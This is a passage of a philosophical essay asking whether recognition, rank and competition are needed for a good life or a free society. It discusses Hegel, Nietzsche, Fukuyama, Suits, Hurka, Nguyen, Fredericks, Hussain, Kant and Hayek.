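In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel dramatised the need for recognition as a fight to the death. Two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge them as a free being. Each risks death to prove that they value something more than staying alive. If one of them dies, the survivor gains nothing, because the dead can't acknowledge anyone. The fight produces a result only when one gives in out of fear and becomes the other's slave.

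In lectures in Paris in the 1930s, the philosopher Alexandre Kojève treated this scene as the key to all of Hegel, and Fukuyama follows his reading. The master wanted recognition from someone whose judgement he could respect, but he gets it from someone he treats as a tool. Fukuyama compares him to a dictator cheered by a crowd that his police have bused into a stadium. The master also stops developing, because he has nothing to do except consume and fight again. The slave has to work, and by working he learns to control his desires, finds that he can reshape nature according to his own ideas, and so arrives at the idea of freedom before he is free.

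Hegel concluded that recognition succeeds only when each person receives it from someone they also recognise. This refutes the hope of gaining real respect through force. Egalitarians often think it also refutes the wish to be above others in general, but it does not rule out the wish for prestige, because people can freely judge that one of them is the better poet. Fukuyama contrasts the dictator with Abraham Lincoln, whose admirers were free to despise him.

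The argument has another gap, because a master could seek recognition from other masters, as European noblemen did when they called one another peers. Hegel's scene shows that each person needs some equals, but not that everybody should be treated as an equal. The obvious further argument is that the slave also has a claim to recognition, which no arrangement among masters can meet.

Kojève believed that modern states had met the wish for recognition by giving all citizens equal rights, and that people were now "completely satisfied". He reasoned that if struggle had made people human, its end would turn them back into contented animals. A visit to Japan changed his mind. He thought that centuries of peace had not made the Japanese into animals, because they had invented arts such as the tea ceremony and flower arranging, in which rival schools competed over refinements of no practical use.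 He concluded that snobbery could keep people human. But the tea ceremony also has exacting standards that take years to master, and Kojève gives no reason to think that the snobbery, rather than the standards, kept people human.

### Nietzsche's two kinds of strife

Friedrich Nietzsche's early essay "Homer's Contest" (1872) starts from the Greek poet Hesiod, who wrote of two goddesses called Eris, or Strife. The cruel one drives people to war, while the other does them good, as when a man sees that his neighbour is rich and hurries to plough and plant, or when potters envy other potters. Nietzsche was struck that the Greeks regarded envy as a gift from a kindly goddess. He thought they had the same appetite for cruelty as other ancient peoples but turned much of it into contests in athletics, drama and speech. He saw philosophy as a contest too, and in a passage quoted by the Nietzsche scholar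 Acampora (2003), he says that Plato attacked Homer out of a "monstrous desire" to take the fallen poet's place.

This defends rivalry but hardly supports hierarchy, since Nietzsche says a contest needs several outstanding people who spur one another on and keep one another within bounds. A permanent winner would end it. He cites the people of Ephesus, who banished Hermodorus because they held that nobody among them should be the best. He thinks that ostracism, the vote by which some Greek cities exiled a leading citizen, originally served to restart the contest. As a warning, he gives the example of the general Miltiades, whose victory at Marathon left him without a rival. Miltiades then used the Athenian fleet to pursue a private grudge, failed, and died in disgrace.

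Nietzsche later became much more hostile to equality. According to Fukuyama, he came to believe that human greatness was possible only in aristocratic societies. The early essay doesn't support this. It gives people who love contests a reason to want strong opponents, and a city that educated only its nobles would produce fewer strong opponents.

### The last man

Fukuyama took from Plato's *Republic* the idea that the soul has a part called *thymos*, or spiritedness, alongside desire and reason. As Fukuyama describes it, *thymos* makes people angry when others treat them as worth less than they think they are, ashamed when they fall short of their own standards, and proud when others value them correctly. He coined the terms isothymia, for the wish to be recognised as other people's equal, and megalothymia, for the wish to be recognised as their superior. Megalothymia motivates both the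 tyrant who conquers a neighbouring country and the pianist who wants to be known as the best interpreter of Beethoven.

A society that satisfied only desire and isothymia might produce what Nietzsche, in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, called the last man. The last man wants warmth, health and mild entertainment, and finds both ruling and obeying too much trouble. Zarathustra describes him to a crowd as a warning, but the crowd asks to become like him. Fukuyama shares much of Nietzsche's contempt for the last man, though not his politics. He argues that people who wanted only to be like everyone else would never push themselves to their limits, and that a society without megalothymia would have little art, poor government and second-rate technology.

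The prediction about art and technology would show at most that the wish is useful, not that it is part of a good life. Fukuyama makes a more important claim about people's limits, which is that nobody surpasses themselves unless they want others to recognise them as superior.

Yet the last man lacks more than the wish to be above others. He also has no difficult aims, won't suffer for anything, and has no standard by which he could be ashamed of himself. Most readers despise him for his laziness and complacency, which have nothing to do with equality. A cellist who works at a phrase for ten years and never asks how she compares with other cellists is nothing like him. The last man is a reason to keep hard aims in a good future, but we would need another argument to show that people must also want to outrank one another.

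### From recognition to rank

Such an argument can be assembled largely from Fukuyama's materials:

1. People need others to recognise their worth.
2. Recognition is worth having only if a person has earned it.
3. If people have to earn recognition, others must be able to deny it to those who haven't.
4. Therefore, in any society that meets this need, some people must rank below others.

The least controversial claim is that people need recognition. Rousseau, Hegel and Nietzsche all accept some version of it. The survey of 123 countries also supports it, but only for a kind of respect that everyone could have at once.

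Fukuyama makes a good case that people must earn recognition for it to be worth having. He illustrates this with Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member. He criticises the American self-esteem movement, which California supported with an official commission in 1987, for assuring people of their worth whatever they did. A father who has gone back to drinking knows it, and a counsellor's praise won't change his opinion of himself. People take more pride in finishing Marine training than in queuing at a soup kitchen.

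These examples concern esteem, but equal recognition works differently, as Fukuyama's own family history shows. *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, a Hindustan Times review of his 2026 memoir, describes how the United States interned his relatives after Pearl Harbor, although some were American citizens. His aunt Fumiko, who was sent to a camp, later wrote that she had forgiven the insults of that time but could not forget the humiliation. The right to be treated like other citizens was worth a great deal to her, even though she hadn't needed to earn it and, in principle, everybody had it.

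Esteem is informative only if others can deny it, but they don't have to deny it to anyone. A driving licence is worth having because examiners can fail any learner, yet every learner in a town might pass, and a whole platoon can get through Marine training. Even Rousseau's case of love, where one person's preference excludes everyone else, creates no general ranking. A woman who prefers her husband to all other men doesn't place those men beneath him, and each of them may come first with someone else.

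A defender could reply that if everyone passed, nobody would admire them for it. Brennan and Pettit's point that observers judge people against what is usual gives this some support. But to reach the conclusion, the defender has to assume that recognition is worth having only when it marks a person as better than others, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Experiments suggest that many people enjoy high status more when they alone have it, but people can enjoy something without needing it for a full life.

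The conclusion also leaves open in what respect some people rank below others. A weak pianist ranks below a strong one at the piano, but that need not mean a lower place in society, and a society can take care that it doesn't.

### A status that only equals can share

The philosopher Devon Cass thinks justice demands such care, and he bases his egalitarian argument on the idea of a positional good. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes goods that are merely sensitive to position from goods that are defined by it. Education is only sensitive to position. A government could make the value of a degree depend less on other people's degrees by creating more good jobs or by stopping employers from rewarding qualifications the work doesn't require. A gold medal is defined by position, because coming first means finishing ahead of everyone else. A committee that gave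 every runner a gold medal would therefore abolish the good rather than spread it.

Cass argues that civic status, a person's rank as a citizen, is also defined by position. Equal civic status has three elements. Citizens need the goods that make them equals, such as the same basic liberties, adequate schooling and healthcare, and limits on differences in wealth. The state must give them these goods because they are equals and not, for example, out of pity for an inferior group. And everyone must know that everyone has them. If people had identical rights but did not know what rights the others had, they would not yet have equal status.

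Economic growth can't make up for inequality in civic status. A poor person may gain from an unequal division of wealth if there is more wealth to divide, but if some citizens have higher civic status, others by definition have lower. Cass concludes that having enough civic status means having as much as anyone else. Even someone who cares only about the worst off, not equality for its own sake, therefore has reason to want equal civic status.

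The argument from recognition to rank leaves out equality, which is also a relation to other people and can be a prize worth struggling for, as it was for many slaves and disenfranchised citizens. Equal civic status also has an advantage over the gold medal, because everyone can hold it at the same time.

Much of Cass's result follows from his definitions, however, which show that inequality destroys equal civic status. To show that equal status matters more than a would-be aristocrat's wish for a higher one, he relies on the principle that a state must respect all its members as equals, which Nietzsche rejected. His argument also doesn't count against rivalry as such. He allows a celebrated actor or athlete far more esteem than other people, provided that fans don't become a lower class of citizen. Esteem can undermine civic equality, though, if audiences regularly admire members of one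 group less for equally good performances. Fukuyama would add that equal citizenship in a country of millions gives people little sense of community, and that residents of a tower block may have full rights yet not know their neighbours. That is a good reason to want other ties as well, such as membership of a choir or a union, but not to want less civic equality.

### Does greatness need lesser people?

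Fukuyama says that a theoretical physicist would rather be admired by the best physicists than by *Time* magazine. The higher the achievement, the fewer people can judge it. If so, admirers who are far less able are of little use to a great physicist, who has every reason to hope that more people become nearly as good. Fukuyama's own example therefore counts against the view, which someone could hold while accepting equal citizenship, that great achievement needs an audience of people who could never match it.

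The best available judges and opponents may also be dead. Wilson (2005), in *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking*, reads "Homer's Contest" as chiefly about a competition between geniuses of different ages. Plato was trying to beat Homer, who had lived centuries earlier. Such a rivalry can be as fierce as any, but it doesn't lower the standing of any living person, and a whole generation of writers could join in without any of them losing to another.

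Hegel's slave does without an audience, at least for a time. A carpenter can tell that a wobbly chair is badly made, whether or not anyone is watching. Fukuyama takes a more extreme case, the mathematician and religious thinker Blaise Pascal, from the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville. Tocqueville marvelled at Pascal and could not conceive that money or love of fame alone had driven him to work as he did. Pascal withdrew to a monastery at thirty-one, and when he caught himself enjoying a conversation with a visitor he pressed himself against a belt of nails. Fukuyama uses him to illustrate what democracies may lose, since Tocqueville thought that leisured, aristocratic societies were better at nurturing such minds. But if Pascal didn't do his greatest work to be recognised as superior, he is a counterexample to the claim that excellence requires megalothymia. He is an imperfect counterexample,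 because in 1658, several years after his conversion, he challenged the mathematicians of Europe to a prize contest on a curve called the cycloid.

Standards also usually involve comparison. A four-minute mile impresses people because so few can run one, and a runner on a planet of faster people would have set another target. But using other people's results to find out what is difficult is different from wanting those people to stay behind. The difference shows in how someone would feel if everyone else caught up. A violinist who wanted to play the concerto beautifully would lose nothing and could now play it with better colleagues, while one who wanted to be the best would lose what they wanted. The examples of great work don't show that great artists have to need other people to be worse.

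### Somewhere for ambition to go

Whatever philosophers think of megalothymia, the wish to be recognised as better than others, people who have it will need an outlet. Fukuyama thinks liberal societies survive partly because they provide plenty of outlets. Business is the most important. Entrepreneurs such as Henry Ford had more money than they could ever spend and valued it as proof of their ability. Fukuyama suggests that Alcibiades, an ambitious Athenian politician who talked his city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily, would have done less damage developing the steam engine. Scientists can compete to master nature, and mountaineers can risk their lives climbing. Politicians may dream of being Caesar, but the checks in the American constitution limit them to becoming a Jimmy Carter or a Ronald Reagan. People with more ordinary ambitions can join churches, unions and clubs, where they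 are recognised by others who know them.

Fukuyama says it is probably healthy for rich democracies that poorer countries absorb some of their restless adventurers, but he treats whether it is good for those countries as a separate question. An outlet for ambition can also fail. Fukuyama told Fitch, in *You Can't Get This Without Making Somebody Else Feel Bad*, that his 1992 book had presented Donald Trump as a man who could satisfy his ambition in property development, but that this turned out not to be enough for him. One case can't show how often this happens, but it casts doubt on the idea that people have a fixed amount of ambition that a safe outlet will release. Success may make them more ambitious, as it seems to have done with Miltiades.

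In 1992 Fukuyama expected the wish for superiority to be a greater threat to democracy in the end than the wish for equality, though he thought the young Americans around him were in greater danger of becoming last men. According to Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), his memoir portrays Trump and Putin as looking back to an age of heroic conflict. He told Dalmia, in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, that people who don't want to be last men drive much of today's extremism, on both the left and the right.

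This diagnosis is hard to test because it treats citizens who revolt as refusing to be last men and those who stay at home as having become last men. Dalmia offered Fukuyama a rival explanation, that liberal governments had fought unwinnable wars and let the middle class decline. Fukuyama replied that earlier generations had lived through worse. He may be right, but he also traces populist anger to the feeling that educated elites look down on ordinary people, and someone who resents this may want only equal respect. He does warn that the wish for equal respect can grow into the wish to be recognised as better. German nationalists in the nineteenth century first demanded a state like other nations had, and soon wanted to dominate their neighbours.

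Fukuyama also told Fitch that megalothymia is less widespread than the wish for equal recognition, and that not everybody feels an absolute need for others to acknowledge their superiority. Anyone who thinks megalothymia belongs to every full human life would have to say that people without it are missing something, however rich their lives are in other ways. It is more plausible that megalothymia matters greatly to some people and hardly at all to others. A good society would then have reason to make room for those who have it, but no reason to instil it in a child who is happy without it.

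## Is competing, or winning, good in itself?

Someone who doesn't care about being recognised as better may still love a hard match. A tennis player might drive for an hour to meet an opponent of her own strength, play with nobody watching and never mention the score. If the match makes her life better, competing has some value that doesn't come from status, and a future without contests would lack that value.

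A close match like hers combines difficulty, a contest and, for one of the players, a victory. These can also occur separately. A climber alone on a mountain faces difficulty without a contest. Children playing rock, paper, scissors have a contest with hardly any difficulty. A finalist whose opponent falls ill beforehand wins without difficulty or a contest. We need to know which of these makes the match valuable before we credit its value to competition.

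### Obstacles that nobody needs

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka explains the definition in *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Hurka and fellow philosopher John Tasioulas. Every game has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Players accept these rules because they want to play. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

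Suits used this definition to defend the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he describes prudence as giving up good things only when we must to get better ones, and as trying to reduce such sacrifices to zero. Perfect prudence would therefore make work unnecessary. Suits imagined a utopia that had reached this point, where people can have any goods they want, are healthy in body and mind, and have plenty of companions and lovers. They have nothing left to strive for unless they choose to make something harder than it needs to be. One of them could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. Suits concluded that people in utopia would fill their lives with games, and that game playing is therefore the supreme good.

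Even if games were the only kind of striving left in utopia, they wouldn't have to be the best thing in life. A retired doctor may spend her days on crosswords without thinking them better than medicine. People in utopia could also listen to music and enjoy their friends' company, and neither is a game. Hurka rejects the claim that games are the supreme good, and *Notes to Philosophy of Sport* (Devine and Lopez Frias 2020) lists both supporters and critics of it. Suits himself saw that people might not be content with a life of games. His Grasshopper has a dream in which he persuades people that everything they do is really a game, and each person he convinces ceases to exist.

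Suits's argument defends chosen obstacles better than it defends competition, because an obstacle need not be an opponent. Some games, such as races, do require opponents, but the carpenter competes with nobody. A utopia of carpenters, climbers and crossword solvers would meet every requirement of Suits's argument without anyone beating anyone else.

### Why hard things are worth doing

Hurka accepts the more modest claim that playing good games is one of the things worth doing for their own sake, and he argues that this is because good games are difficult. He says we usually count something as an achievement only if it is hard. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. He also draws on Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives people the pleasures of any activity they choose.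 Someone on the machine may feel as if they are climbing Everest without climbing anything. Hurka infers that achieving goals in the real world, through more than luck, is part of a good life.

He compares achievements using a deliberately artificial model. Each goal a person achieves is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a chess player wins by controlling the centre and trapping the enemy king, and each of these takes two smaller steps. The four small steps are worth 1 unit each, the two intermediate goals are worth 3 each, and the win is worth 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7 in total. Complex activities therefore have more value, and their complexity also helps make them difficult.

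Hurka thinks that loving difficulty for its own sake is a further good. A golfer who plays only for money misses it. The baseball player Pete Rose was notorious for how badly he wanted to win, but he also loved the challenge itself. During a World Series game in 1975, he told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

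In Hurka's model, winning adds value. A player who wins gets 17 units, while one who plays equally well but loses through bad luck gets 10. The extra 7 units are for reaching the goal, not for defeating somebody. If both players had instead climbed a mountain by an equally complex route, each could have had 17. So if victory is good because it is a success, contests give only the winner a good that other difficult activities can give to everyone.

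The philosopher Gwendolyn Bradford measures difficulty by how much intense effort an activity requires and how long that effort lasts. Her measure accounts for the difficulty of weightlifting better than Hurka's model, in which brute strength counts for little. It may also make achievement less dependent on talent. If difficulty depends on the effort a task requires of the particular person doing it, a beginner who struggles through a simple cello study may achieve as much as a professional who plays a concerto comfortably.

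Tasioulas argues that play matters more than achievement to the value of games, while *Games and the Good Life* objects to both views and defends an alternative. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the beauty players can experience in their own actions, such as the elegance of a well-judged move. Hurka (2022) agrees that this beauty has value but doubts that it explains as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. None of these goods requires anyone's defeat, because people can play, move gracefully and do difficult things without opponents.

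Hurka also ranks games below equally difficult work that does some good. He thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but not as much as Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the steps of treating a disease, but they would know that pushing a button would cure it. They would lose the good of doing something hard that somebody needed, and having rivals wouldn't restore it.

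### What an opponent adds

The philosopher Robert Simon's well-known defence of opponents treats athletic competition as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence", according to Hamilton College's description of *Fair Play*. A tennis opponent can notice a weak backhand and start hitting every ball to it, whereas a mountain does not adjust to a climber's weaknesses. By trying to win, each player gives the other a test that neither could have had alone, and a player who holds back out of kindness weakens that test. Nietzsche similarly thought that a good contest needs several strong rivals.

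This makes a match cooperative at one level and win-lose at another. The players cooperate by turning up, keeping to the rules and trying hard, and both can benefit from the match, but every point one wins counts against the other. Suppose a close match is worth 10 units to each player, and the result adds 2 for the winner and takes 2 from the loser. They end up with 12 and 8, so both are better off than if they hadn't played. If the result of the same match instead adds 15 for the winner and takes 15 from the loser, they end up with 25 and −5, so the loser would have been better off not playing.

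The philosopher Scott Kretchmar objects that Simon understates how much athletes want to win. As Nguyen summarises the objection in *Competition as Cooperation*, athletes want to win as well as to be tested, and talk of a shared quest sounds like something losers tell themselves. Losing also has to matter for a player to get satisfaction from making up for it next time. Nguyen also objects that if basketball players cared only about excellence, they would pass up easy shots to attempt spectacular ones, and would set one another challenges of just the right difficulty. People do this in training rather than in matches.

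Nguyen's solution is that people can adopt a goal temporarily because pursuing it is worthwhile. Someone playing a board game starts to care about winning, since the game is no good otherwise, and stops caring when it ends. Nguyen calls this "striving play". If both players value the struggle and not the victory, each helps the other get what they really want by trying to win. Nguyen thinks this ability to take on goals for the sake of an experience is distinctively human (*Games and the art of agency*).

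Players need a game that suits them and opponents of about their own strength, as well as the right attitude. Nguyen imagines an expert martial artist who enjoys humiliating cocky beginners, and a husband who gets back at his wife by suggesting *Diplomacy*, a board game about lying to friends, which he expects her to hate. The beginners and the wife agree to play but get nothing good from it.

Many athletes clearly value winning itself, and Nguyen accepts that their rivalry can't become wholly cooperative. *The compatibility of zero-sum logic and mutualism in sport* (2018) argues that athletes can still wholeheartedly seek both victory and shared excellence. That seems true of Pete Rose, who wanted to win as much as anyone but still thought the game he lost was great.

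Victory is also an unreliable sign of excellence. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* describes the philosopher Nicholas Dixon's argument that the better side sometimes loses, for example because of a freak gust of wind. Someone who wants to win as proof of being good should therefore take little comfort from a lucky win. If an opponent fell ill before the final, most players would be disappointed to receive the trophy without a match, because they want to beat someone who is trying to stop them. Victory seems to add something to a hard contest but to have little value without one.

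Opponents also have to pay close attention to each other. An essay in The Point draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who treated conflict as one of the basic forms of social life. The essay describes playing about a dozen games with the same relatives and knowing how each of them tends to play every one. Such knowledge is a kind of intimacy, although people who sing or cook together for years acquire something similar.

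### Wanting what others then can't have

Wanting to win, unlike wanting to do one's best, means wanting something that the opponent then can't have. Fredericks (2018), in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, argues that people should have fewer of these exclusionary desires when they can do so without giving up something at least as important. Whether a desire is exclusionary depends on how a person thinks of what they want. A student can be glad that the whole class got top marks if she wanted them to confirm that she understands the course, but not if she wanted to outperform the class.

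Fredericks argues that exclusionary desires and competition encourage each other, and that competition does harm. For this she relies mainly on the writer Alfie Kohn, who in *No Contest* (1986) attacked the common beliefs that competition is inevitable, brings out people's best work, is the best way to have fun, and builds character. Kohn reports that when a researcher named Orlick taught a group of children non-competitive games, all the girls and two-thirds of the boys preferred them to games with opponents. Kohn also says that people can get the satisfaction of striving by trying to beat their own earlier results, and that losing, which most people do in most competitions, makes them doubt themselves.

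Orlick's result suggests that many children like games without opponents once they have tried some, though novelty may have been part of the appeal. It doesn't show that the other boys were wrong to prefer contests. Kohn's point about losing applies to a marathon with thousands of runners, but a two-player game has a winner for every loser, and evenly matched opponents win about as often as they lose.

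Fredericks supports part of Kohn's case with newer research, including studies linking greater competition among students to more cheating and an article arguing that competitive business settings encourage corruption. In a 2014 experiment by Feltovich and Ejebu, participants made saving and spending decisions over an imaginary lifetime. Those who could see how they ranked against others tended to save too little and earned less overall. These examples show that competition can do harm, but showing that it usually does would require a review of all the evidence. They mostly concern grades, careers and money, so they are weak evidence about a voluntary game of tennis. Fredericks also acknowledges that she found no studies of exclusionary desires themselves. The philosopher Ann Cudd agrees with much of what Kohn says about competition's bad effects and defends competition only insofar as it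 involves cooperation.

Fredericks's other argument is that generous people will mostly avoid exclusionary desires. They want others to have good things, but an exclusionary desire can be satisfied only if others go without. Her example is chess, where wanting to win amounts in practice to wanting the other player to lose.

The same result would satisfy both desires, but Fredericks also holds that people can want the same thing for better or worse reasons. A parent who quits smoking to protect the children has a better motive than one who quits to have whiter teeth. By the same reasoning, a player who hopes to win and feels sorry for the loser is better than one who enjoys the loser's disappointment. Generosity may even require wanting to win, because someone who came for a hard game of chess will get a worse one from an opponent too kind to try to beat them.

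Fredericks doesn't want to abolish sport. She thinks it could survive without exclusionary desires, because athletes can play for fun, for a personal best or to meet a fixed standard. She also argues that if sport has value in itself, the value can't come from exclusionary desires, since they motivate only some athletes some of the time. This doesn't follow, because a fierce desire to win might make some matches better even though others are good without it. Similarly, love may be a large part of what makes some marriages good, even though other marriages are loveless.

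Fredericks argues that motives other than wanting to be the best can be enough for great achievement, though a critic might reply that people would achieve much less without that desire. Marie Curie's desire to know the truth could have sustained her research, and Jonas Salk's desire to protect public health could have led him to his polio vaccine. Fredericks also cites a 1978 study that linked the highest scientific attainment with low competitiveness. Not every admired feat is worth the sacrifices it requires, and some kinds of excellence aren't comparative. Everyone could be knowledgeable or just, and it is easier to become so among people who already are. These replies show that great work doesn't always need exclusionary desires, but Fredericks grants that such desires may motivate some people more strongly than anything else would. She says she would modify her view if research showed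 that people perform better because of them.

Fredericks also considers exclusionary desires that seem unselfish. A teacher may want to be the best for the sake of her students, and a politician may want to become president for the good of the country. Fredericks replies that the teacher may only want to be as good as she can be, which excludes nobody, and that if the politician really wants what is best for everyone, the losing candidates will share in the benefit. Some say that virtuous people want prizes to go to whoever deserves them, but she answers that virtuous people often want others to have more than they deserve, as parents do for their children. Even when a desire is selfish, she thinks we should rarely blame the person and should try to change the social conditions that produced it.

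### Prizes that people can't do without

The philosopher Waheed Hussain criticised the rules under which people compete rather than their desires. In *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), he imagined two patients who both need the only available kidney. It could go to the winner of a lottery or of a tennis match. One patient goes without in either case, but only the match gives the patients a reason to defeat each other.

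Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, either can get tenure, a permanent post, by doing good enough work, whatever happens to the other. Each has a 50% chance. The department then replaces the two posts with one, for whoever does better. Each still has a 50% chance, but every paper one publishes now damages the other's prospects, and neither can hold back for the other's sake without hurting her own. Hussain was himself up for tenure while his paper was under review, according to a philosopher who had studied with him and spoke to Young (2022) for *Does Our Academic System Unnecessarily Pit People Against Each Other?*

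Hussain thought the new rules were worse even though they were just as fair. He argued that the department would be giving the two professors strong reasons to disregard each other's hopes even if they were such good friends that they could never fall out, so the problem wasn't bad feeling. The guaranteed unequal result wasn't the whole problem either. He compared two other tenure schemes, one competitive and one not, that were equally likely to treat the candidates alike, and he still thought the competitive one was worse.

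His explanation is that some relationships require people to care about one another's success. Colleagues should care about each other's careers, and fellow citizens should care whether everyone can get what they need to live freely, including education and health care. Institutions shouldn't give them serious reasons not to care. If people can get health insurance only through a job, and there aren't enough jobs for everyone who wants one, each applicant threatens the others' health care. People who think citizens owe each other only fair treatment won't accept this argument, though many of them would probably still be uneasy about the tennis match for the kidney.

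The objection doesn't apply to most games because players can leave whenever they like and don't stand to lose much. Hussain shows how it could come to apply to a game. A married couple start playing Scrabble to decide who washes the dishes. The stakes gradually rise until the spouse with the worse record will have to give up a career if the couple have children, and refusing to play counts as losing. The rules haven't changed, but each spouse now has a strong reason to disregard what the other wants from life.

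Hussain proposed two remedies. A society can take important goods out of competition, for example by giving a college place to every student who reaches a fixed standard. Students would still have a reason to work hard, but no one's admission would keep another student out. A society can also keep the competition but lower the stakes. If everyone has basic health care, people can compete for jobs that bring shorter waiting times without threatening one another's treatment. In the tennis example, this is like making the result worth 2 units instead of 15.

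In *The more the merrier*, Kendall replies that large competitions do much less damage to solidarity, and that when about a hundred people compete, each can have almost full solidarity with every other. This is plausible for any two of them, because one applicant among a hundred makes little difference to another's chances. But an applicant who needs the job for health care must still ignore the harm their success would do to the others taken together, since someone else would miss out on the job. A large competition may therefore create fewer personal enemies but leave the losers no safer.

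### A chess club that stops caring

Suppose a chess club ranks its members by their results and awards a cup each year. Then the members stop caring who wins. What they lose depends on whether they stop caring only after a game or during it as well.

If the members still try to win during a game and forget the result afterwards, their games will be as hard as before. Nguyen calls this striving play. The members lose the pleasure of climbing the ladder and the chance to avenge a loss in last June's final. The club also needs to match players of similar strength, but the secretary can keep private ratings and use them only for that. The members may even enjoy their games more. The University of Utah's *A Philosopher and Fly Fisherman's Take on Games* (2026) reports Nguyen's view that games can become toxic when the final goal makes players lose sight of everything along the way.

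If the members don't care who wins even during a game, the chess gets worse. A player under attack has no reason to look for the best defence, so her opponent's daring sacrifice may succeed only because she didn't bother to refute it. Even friends who play for the beauty of the combinations have to care during the game, since a combination is beautiful partly because it works against the best replies. Finding those replies means looking for moves that might save the game, so the friends have to try to win even if they don't mind losing.

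Members who have stopped trying to win could find some of what they miss elsewhere. Chess problems are often beautiful, and solving one means reaching a hard goal without beating anyone. Studying old games together would give the members company, and playing string quartets would require them to pay each other just as much attention. But none of these activities involves another person finding their weaknesses and using them. A computer can do that better than any member, but it can't enjoy the game with them.

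A contest between people therefore offers something that the alternatives don't fully replace. Still, someone who spends Thursday evenings playing quartets doesn't seem to have a seriously worse life than someone who spends them playing chess. The chess players also need to want to win only during the game, and playing gives them no reason to want a higher place in their club, let alone in society.

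The change is hardest on a member who still wants the cup. Solving problems can't make up for it, because winning the cup means that the others haven't won it. If the secretary paired her with a beginner every week, she would win every game but probably soon leave, because she wants to beat people who are trying just as hard to beat her and who mind losing as much as she does. Her fellow members can give her hard games, but they can't make themselves mind losing, so she may be happier at a club that still plays for a cup.

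## Does a society need real conflict to stay free and inventive?

Several thinkers hold that a society without serious conflict would stagnate or lose its freedom. A conflict is serious if the losers have to live with the result, as people do when they lose an election, a business or a war, unlike the loser of a chess tournament. These thinkers value conflict for its effects, so their arguments fail wherever a society could get the same benefits with less harm. They also mean very different things by conflict, from war to the mere freedom to disagree and to choose between rivals.

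### Trees in a forest

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), argued that people develop their abilities through "unsocial sociability". They want company, but each also wants their own way and expects others to resist, knowing how ready they are to resist others themselves. In Kant's account, this resistance makes people overcome their laziness. Vanity, greed and love of power drive them to seek rank among people they can't stand but can't bring themselves to leave, and in the process they develop talents, taste and eventually morality. Without this resistance, Kant thought, people would have lived good-natured lives like the shepherds of Arcadia, but their talents would have remained undeveloped.

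Kant thought conflict did the most good within limits. He wrote that trees in a forest grow tall and straight because they compete for air and light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. He thought people likewise need a state that leaves them free to oppose one another but protects each person's freedom from the rest. He wanted a similar order among states. Wars and arms races use up resources that governments could spend on educating their citizens, and he expected them to exhaust states until they formed a league. He thought states could have reached this step without war, since "reason could have told them at the beginning" to take it. He worried that human vitality might "fall asleep" in a lasting peace, but he thought endless war was more dangerous.

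But the trees are also like Hirsch's crowd on tiptoe. Each would get about as much light if they were all half as tall, and their straight trunks are useful to carpenters rather than to the trees themselves. Kant partly accepted this, writing that Nature seems to have cared about people's development and not about whether they lived well. He compared early generations to workers on a building that only the last generation will live in. That leaves open whether the last generation must keep striving in the same way.

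Kant gave little evidence that only friction between people can develop talent. According to *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), he offered his history as an "idea", by which he meant a concept that guides inquiry. Such an idea can suggest what historians should look for, but they still have to find it. Curiosity and love of a craft also motivate people to work, and people who have enough of either don't need rivals to motivate them.

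### What nobody knows in advance

The ten rivals who used up 90 units competing for a prize of 100 were equally able, and everyone knew what the prize was worth. The economist Friedrich Hayek would have agreed that their contest was pointless. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, he argued that competition makes sense only when people don't know the essential facts. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. If anyone really knew everything that economists take as given in their models, competition would be "a highly wasteful method" of organising production.

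In an economy, nobody knows everything that people want, how urgently they want it or who can supply it most cheaply. Much of this knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities, which people couldn't write down for a ministry. A cook may notice that an empty shop by the station would do well selling soup. If she tries it, she learns from her profit or loss whether to continue, and others learn whether the idea is worth copying. Hayek thought prices were useful mainly because they show people what to do, and less because they make people work harder. His defence differs from Kant's in that it would apply even to people who were never lazy.

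Competition in Hayek's sense has to disappoint some people. Sellers must copy a better method or lose income, a pressure he called "a kind of impersonal coercion". But the soup seller and her rivals can compete without wishing one another harm or being ruined if they fail. Hayek opposed guaranteeing any particular group its place in the economy, yet he suggested a way to cushion falls in pay. Employers as a group would promise workers as a group their previous total real wages plus a share of any extra profits. Each worker would be guaranteed five-sixths of their old pay, so someone who had earned 36,000 would get at least 30,000 in the first year. The rest would depend on how their firm or industry had done, and growing industries could still attract people with higher pay.

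Hayek admitted that nobody can test his theory in the cases that matter, because an observer who already knew what there was to discover wouldn't need competition to discover it. He relied instead on history, which he thought showed that societies with competition discover more. That is a good reason to let people try things without asking permission, but not to let them attack one another. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, adds that innovations have unpredictable effects, so faster discovery doesn't always serve the common good. For example, an oil company may discover that adding lead to petrol stops engines knocking, and its competitors may copy it long before anyone measures the lead in children's blood.

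People can sometimes learn what works without a contest. A hospital can compare two treatments by assigning patients to them at random, and the doctors giving each treatment can hope for the same result. But somebody has to allow the trial, and Hayek feared that majorities would stop the few from experimenting. Independent clinics that try different methods, and patients who can choose between them, protect against this even if the clinics are on friendly terms.

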